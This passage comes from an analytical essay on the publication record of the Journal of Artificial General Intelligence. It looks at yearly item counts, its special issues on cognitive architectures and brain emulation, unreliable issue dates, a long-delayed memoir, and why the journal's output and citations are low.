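| 2025 | 15 | 1 | 2 | Exploration of cognitive architectures (2) |
| 2026 | 16 | 1 (May) | Not counted | – |

The issue counts up to 2025 come from the list of volumes on the publisher's page for *Volume 3 (2012): Issue 1 (May 2012)*. Most of the item counts come from dblp, and two of them need explaining.

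The journal published 12 items in 2013, as the publisher lists, but dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 4* has only 11. The missing item is *Conceptual Commitments of AGI Systems* (Dindo, Marshall and colleagues, 2014), which contains an editorial, six commentaries and a reply, and takes up 36 pages of the year's second issue. dblp may have missed it because the publisher's copyright line for it omits the authors' names.

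The figure for 2018 is inferred. Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues' *Learning and decision-making in artificial animals* (2018) starts on page 55, so at least one other article came before it. ScienceGate counted 58 documents in the journal up to 2021, and the other volumes account for 55, which leaves three for 2018. If 2018 had only two, the total would be 62 and the yearly average would barely change.

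### Two issues a year?

The publisher lists the journal as publishing two issues a year. At that rate it would have produced 32 issues from 2010 to 2025, but it produced 21. It reached two issues in only five of those years: 2010, 2012, 2013, 2019 and 2020.

The number of issues slightly overstates JAGI's output, because some issues are very small. Six of the 22 contain a single item, including Volume 8, Issue 1 (December 2017), whose only article is Naoto Yoshida's "Homeostatic Agent for General Environment". Authors and librarians therefore cannot count on two issues of several articles each year.

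Item counts are also an uneven measure of output. The publisher registered the 2020 commentaries as one item, while the journal listed each contribution to its 2010 special issue separately. The journal published more pages in 2020 (185) than in 2010 (155). A single article can also be as long as a short book. The first item in dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 7* is a 103-page account of Sigma, a computer model of the mind. Output did fall after 2013, but the item counts exaggerate the drop.

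### The special issues behind the early peaks

Special issues account for 22 of the 32 items published up to 2013. The other ten average two a year over the journal's first five years. From 2014 to 2025 the journal published 21 items outside special issues and the 2015 creativity issue, or about 1.8 a year. The rate of ordinary publication has therefore barely changed, and most of the decline in total output came from fewer guest editors bringing in batches of papers.

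The first batch came in December 2010, from Christian Lebiere, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Walter Warwick. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms, such as memories and learning rules, that researchers can use to build models of many mental tasks. Claims about an architecture are hard to compare if each research group picks its own task, so much of this issue dealt with one shared problem, the Dynamic Stocks and Flows task. In this task, a person tries to keep the water in a tank at a target level while other flows add and remove water. A good model has to reproduce how people behave, including their mistakes, so a program that controlled the tank perfectly would be a poor model.

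dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 2* shows how differently the contributors went about it. David Peebles and Adrian Banks used ACT-R, one of the best-known cognitive architectures, while Marc Halbrügge made a case for keeping the model simple. Terrence Stewart and Robert West wrote about how to test whether a model and a person are equivalent. This was closer to experimental psychology than anything in the first issue, where all three research articles were theoretical.

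The special issue of December 2012, edited by Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel and Ricardo Sanz, was about self-programming, in which a system extends its own code as it learns. If engineers cannot write a general intelligence by hand, perhaps they can write a smaller system that grows in this way. The editors called such approaches "constructivist" because the system builds much of its own structure. The contributions listed in dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 3* include Sergio Pissanetzky's proposal for a new mathematical logic and Wojciech Skaba's description of AGINAO, a working self-programming engine. Frank van der Velde wrote about learning "constructions", a term from linguistics for learned pairings of form and meaning.

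Two special issues followed in 2013. The one on conceptual commitments had a target article, invited commentaries and a reply, a format the journal used again in 2020. The target article was *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition* (2014), by Stan Franklin and three colleagues. LIDA is another cognitive architecture. Franklin and his colleagues pointed out that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers still disagree about perception, memory, attention and much else. Anyone who wants to build a whole mind can't wait for them to agree, so has to adopt tentative hypotheses, which are the "commitments" of the title.

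The commentators mostly compared LIDA's commitments with their own. John Laird described Soar's, and Wang wrote about those of AGI projects in general. Olivier Georgeon and David Aha proposed another commitment, "radical interactionism". Antonio Chella discussed LIDA's commitment to consciousness, and Travis Wiltshire and three co-authors asked whether LIDA agents, with or without bodies, could be socially interactive. The exchange was useful because the field had many architectures and few shared tests, and assumptions are easier to dispute when they are stated.

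The other special issue of 2013 is the journal's largest by number of items. Randal Koene and Diana Deca edited Volume 4, Issue 3 (December 2013), on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail that a computer could run the copy. In the title of their editorial, they describe emulation as "system identification", an engineering term for working out a model of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs.

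Only some of the issue's 194 pages concern how to achieve emulation. Daniel Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale considered the prospects for emulation within the next half-century, and Jeff Alstott looked for bottlenecks that might stop it. Kamil Muzyka outlined how the law of personhood might apply to emulated humans. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg asked whether the technology was dangerous. The journal's aims allow almost any technical approach to AGI, but these articles extended beyond technical work to forecasting, law and safety.

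The journal has published nothing on this scale since 2015. That year's volume opens with an editorial on computational creativity by Tarek Besold, Kai-Uwe Kühnberger and Tony Veale. The articles that follow, listed in dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 6*, include one on generating song lyrics and another on solving word puzzles. The volume looks like a special issue, though the publisher does not call it one.

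### Why the dates mislead

JAGI's issue dates can be a year off from when an article came out, and some of the dates are impossible.

All 12 items of the 2013 volume went online in April 2014. The publisher dates issue 1 to both March and November 2013, and issue 2 to both June and December. June cannot be right for issue 2, because Dindo and colleagues submitted their commentaries on 30 September and the journal accepted them on 2 December. The earlier dates probably come from a planned schedule that the journal did not keep.

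Later volumes have the opposite problem, with issues dated early in the year and articles that appeared months later. The 2021 issue is dated January, but three of its four articles went online in April, June and November, according to the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence page. The 2023 issue is dated March, and its second article appeared in December. The 2018 article on artificial animals is in an issue dated March, but the journal didn't accept it until June. Wang didn't even submit his 2019 article until March, although its issue is dated January.

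The most likely explanation is that the journal now opens one issue a year and adds articles as they become ready. Many online journals do this so that a finished paper doesn't have to wait for others. The month on the issue would then be a poor guide to when each article was published.

The journal's output for a given year depends on whether items are counted by issue date or online date. The year 2014 has only two items by issue date, but it is the busiest year by online date, with at least 13: the whole 2013 volume in April and Goertzel's survey of the field in December. For the same reason, a bibliography can reasonably date the brain emulation papers to either 2013 or 2014. Someone trying to establish who published an idea first should use the submission and online dates, not the month on the issue.

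### Three years for a memoir

Paul Rosenbloom, an emeritus professor at the University of Southern California, submitted *In Search of Insight* (2025), a memoir of his research career, to JAGI on 27 August 2022. According to the paper's record, the journal accepted it on 22 January 2024 and published it on 26 November 2025, three years and three months after submission.

The first stage, up to acceptance, took 17 months, which is slow but not extraordinary. The paper is 59 pages long in print, and a referee would have had to judge an unusual mixture of what Rosenbloom calls an intellectual memoir and a philosophy of science. He describes his method as "architectural exploration", which means venturing into a complicated subject and looking for a fixed structure that captures what he finds there. By temperament he is neither a theorist who proves theorems nor an experimentalist. He applies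 the method to his own models of the mind, then to a "Common Model" meant to capture a consensus about humanlike minds, and finally to computing as a whole. An appendix gives his maxims for a research career, one of which is to write what you want to say before considering where to publish it. Probably few journals would have accepted the resulting paper.

The second wait, 22 months from acceptance to publication, is much harder to explain. The artificial-animals article took about 13 months to be accepted and then six weeks to appear. Wang's article on defining AI went online a week after acceptance. Rosenbloom's text refers to his work from 2025, so he was evidently still revising it after the journal had accepted it, which may have caused some of the delay. The journal may also have held the memoir in order to publish it with other papers. It came out in a special issue on the exploration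 of cognitive architectures, whose only other content is a two-page introduction by Lebiere, who also handled the manuscript. Lebiere submitted the introduction on 20 November 2025, the journal accepted it the next day, and the memoir was online within the week.

JAGI published nothing in 2024, even though it had an accepted article for nearly all of that year, so a lack of good manuscripts can't fully explain the missing volume. The gap in 2011 may have a different cause, since the journal moved to an outside platform that year.

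### Why the output is so low

The journal published few papers partly because AGI researchers could also publish at a conference, which offered a fixed deadline, an audience and publication within months. Atlantis Press' *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (2009)* contains 46 articles, while the journal published four items that year.

The comparison needs some care because the conference limited full papers to six pages. At that length, 46 of them total at most 276 pages, and JAGI published more than that in 2013. Some researchers also contributed to both. Hutter and Hibbard each had a conference paper and a JAGI article in 2009. Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick contributed a paper to the same conference on predicting how people perform in an open-ended task, and the following year they edited JAGI's special issue on model comparison. So the conference drew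 short papers away from JAGI but also supplied it with authors and guest editors. It is unclear from the numbers which effect was larger.

The journal has also depended on rather few people. From 2016 to 2021 it published about 17 items. Claes Strannegård was the lead author of three, and Samuel Alexander wrote or co-wrote another three, all on the measurement or limits of intelligence in reward-seeking agents. Earlier contributors also returned. In Volume 12, dated 2021, dblp lists part two of Hutter's article from the first issue and a paper Hibbard co-wrote with Alexander. Such loyalty helps a small journal, but the journal will publish little in a year when two or three regulars have nothing to submit.

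The journal's small output seems to reflect a shortage of submissions more than high standards, although Goertzel remembered Wang choosing quality over quantity. The publisher gives a rejection rate of more than 30 per cent. At exactly 30 per cent, 3.7 published items a year would imply only about five submissions, and JAGI would still be tiny if it accepted them all. The true rate could be much higher. But if the journal had received 46 manuscripts a year, as many as that one conference published, it would have had to reject 92 per cent of them, and a publisher would be unlikely to describe that as "more than 30 per cent". This calculation is rough, because editorials and invited commentaries don't go through the same selection.

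The remaining explanation is that the editors, who are probably unpaid, had too little time. That could account for the memoir's long wait after acceptance and for the batch of April 2014, when a whole year's articles went online together. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and the publisher's reorganisation that January could just as well have caused the batch.

The decline in special issues is the best-supported of these explanations, because it accounts for most of the difference in output between the early years and the later ones. It doesn't explain why the journal has published so few regular papers from the beginning. The most convincing reasons for that are competition from the conference and a small pool of authors.

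### Few articles, but are they read?

JAGI publishes very little, but it can still matter if people use its articles. The most likely to be used are Goertzel's survey and Wang's article on defining AI. Goertzel's 48-page survey compares mathematical, engineering and biologically inspired ways of defining AGI and reviews the community's progress, which makes it a convenient reference for anyone introducing the subject. Wang's article at least drew the commentaries of 2020.

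ScienceGate gives the journal as a whole an h-index of 9, which means that at least 49 of the 58 documents it counted up to 2021 had nine or fewer citations in its data. Aggregators miss many citations, especially from books and preprints, so the true citation counts are probably higher. The h-index would also be 9 whether Goertzel's survey had ten citations or several thousand, so it doesn't show how widely the leading articles are cited.
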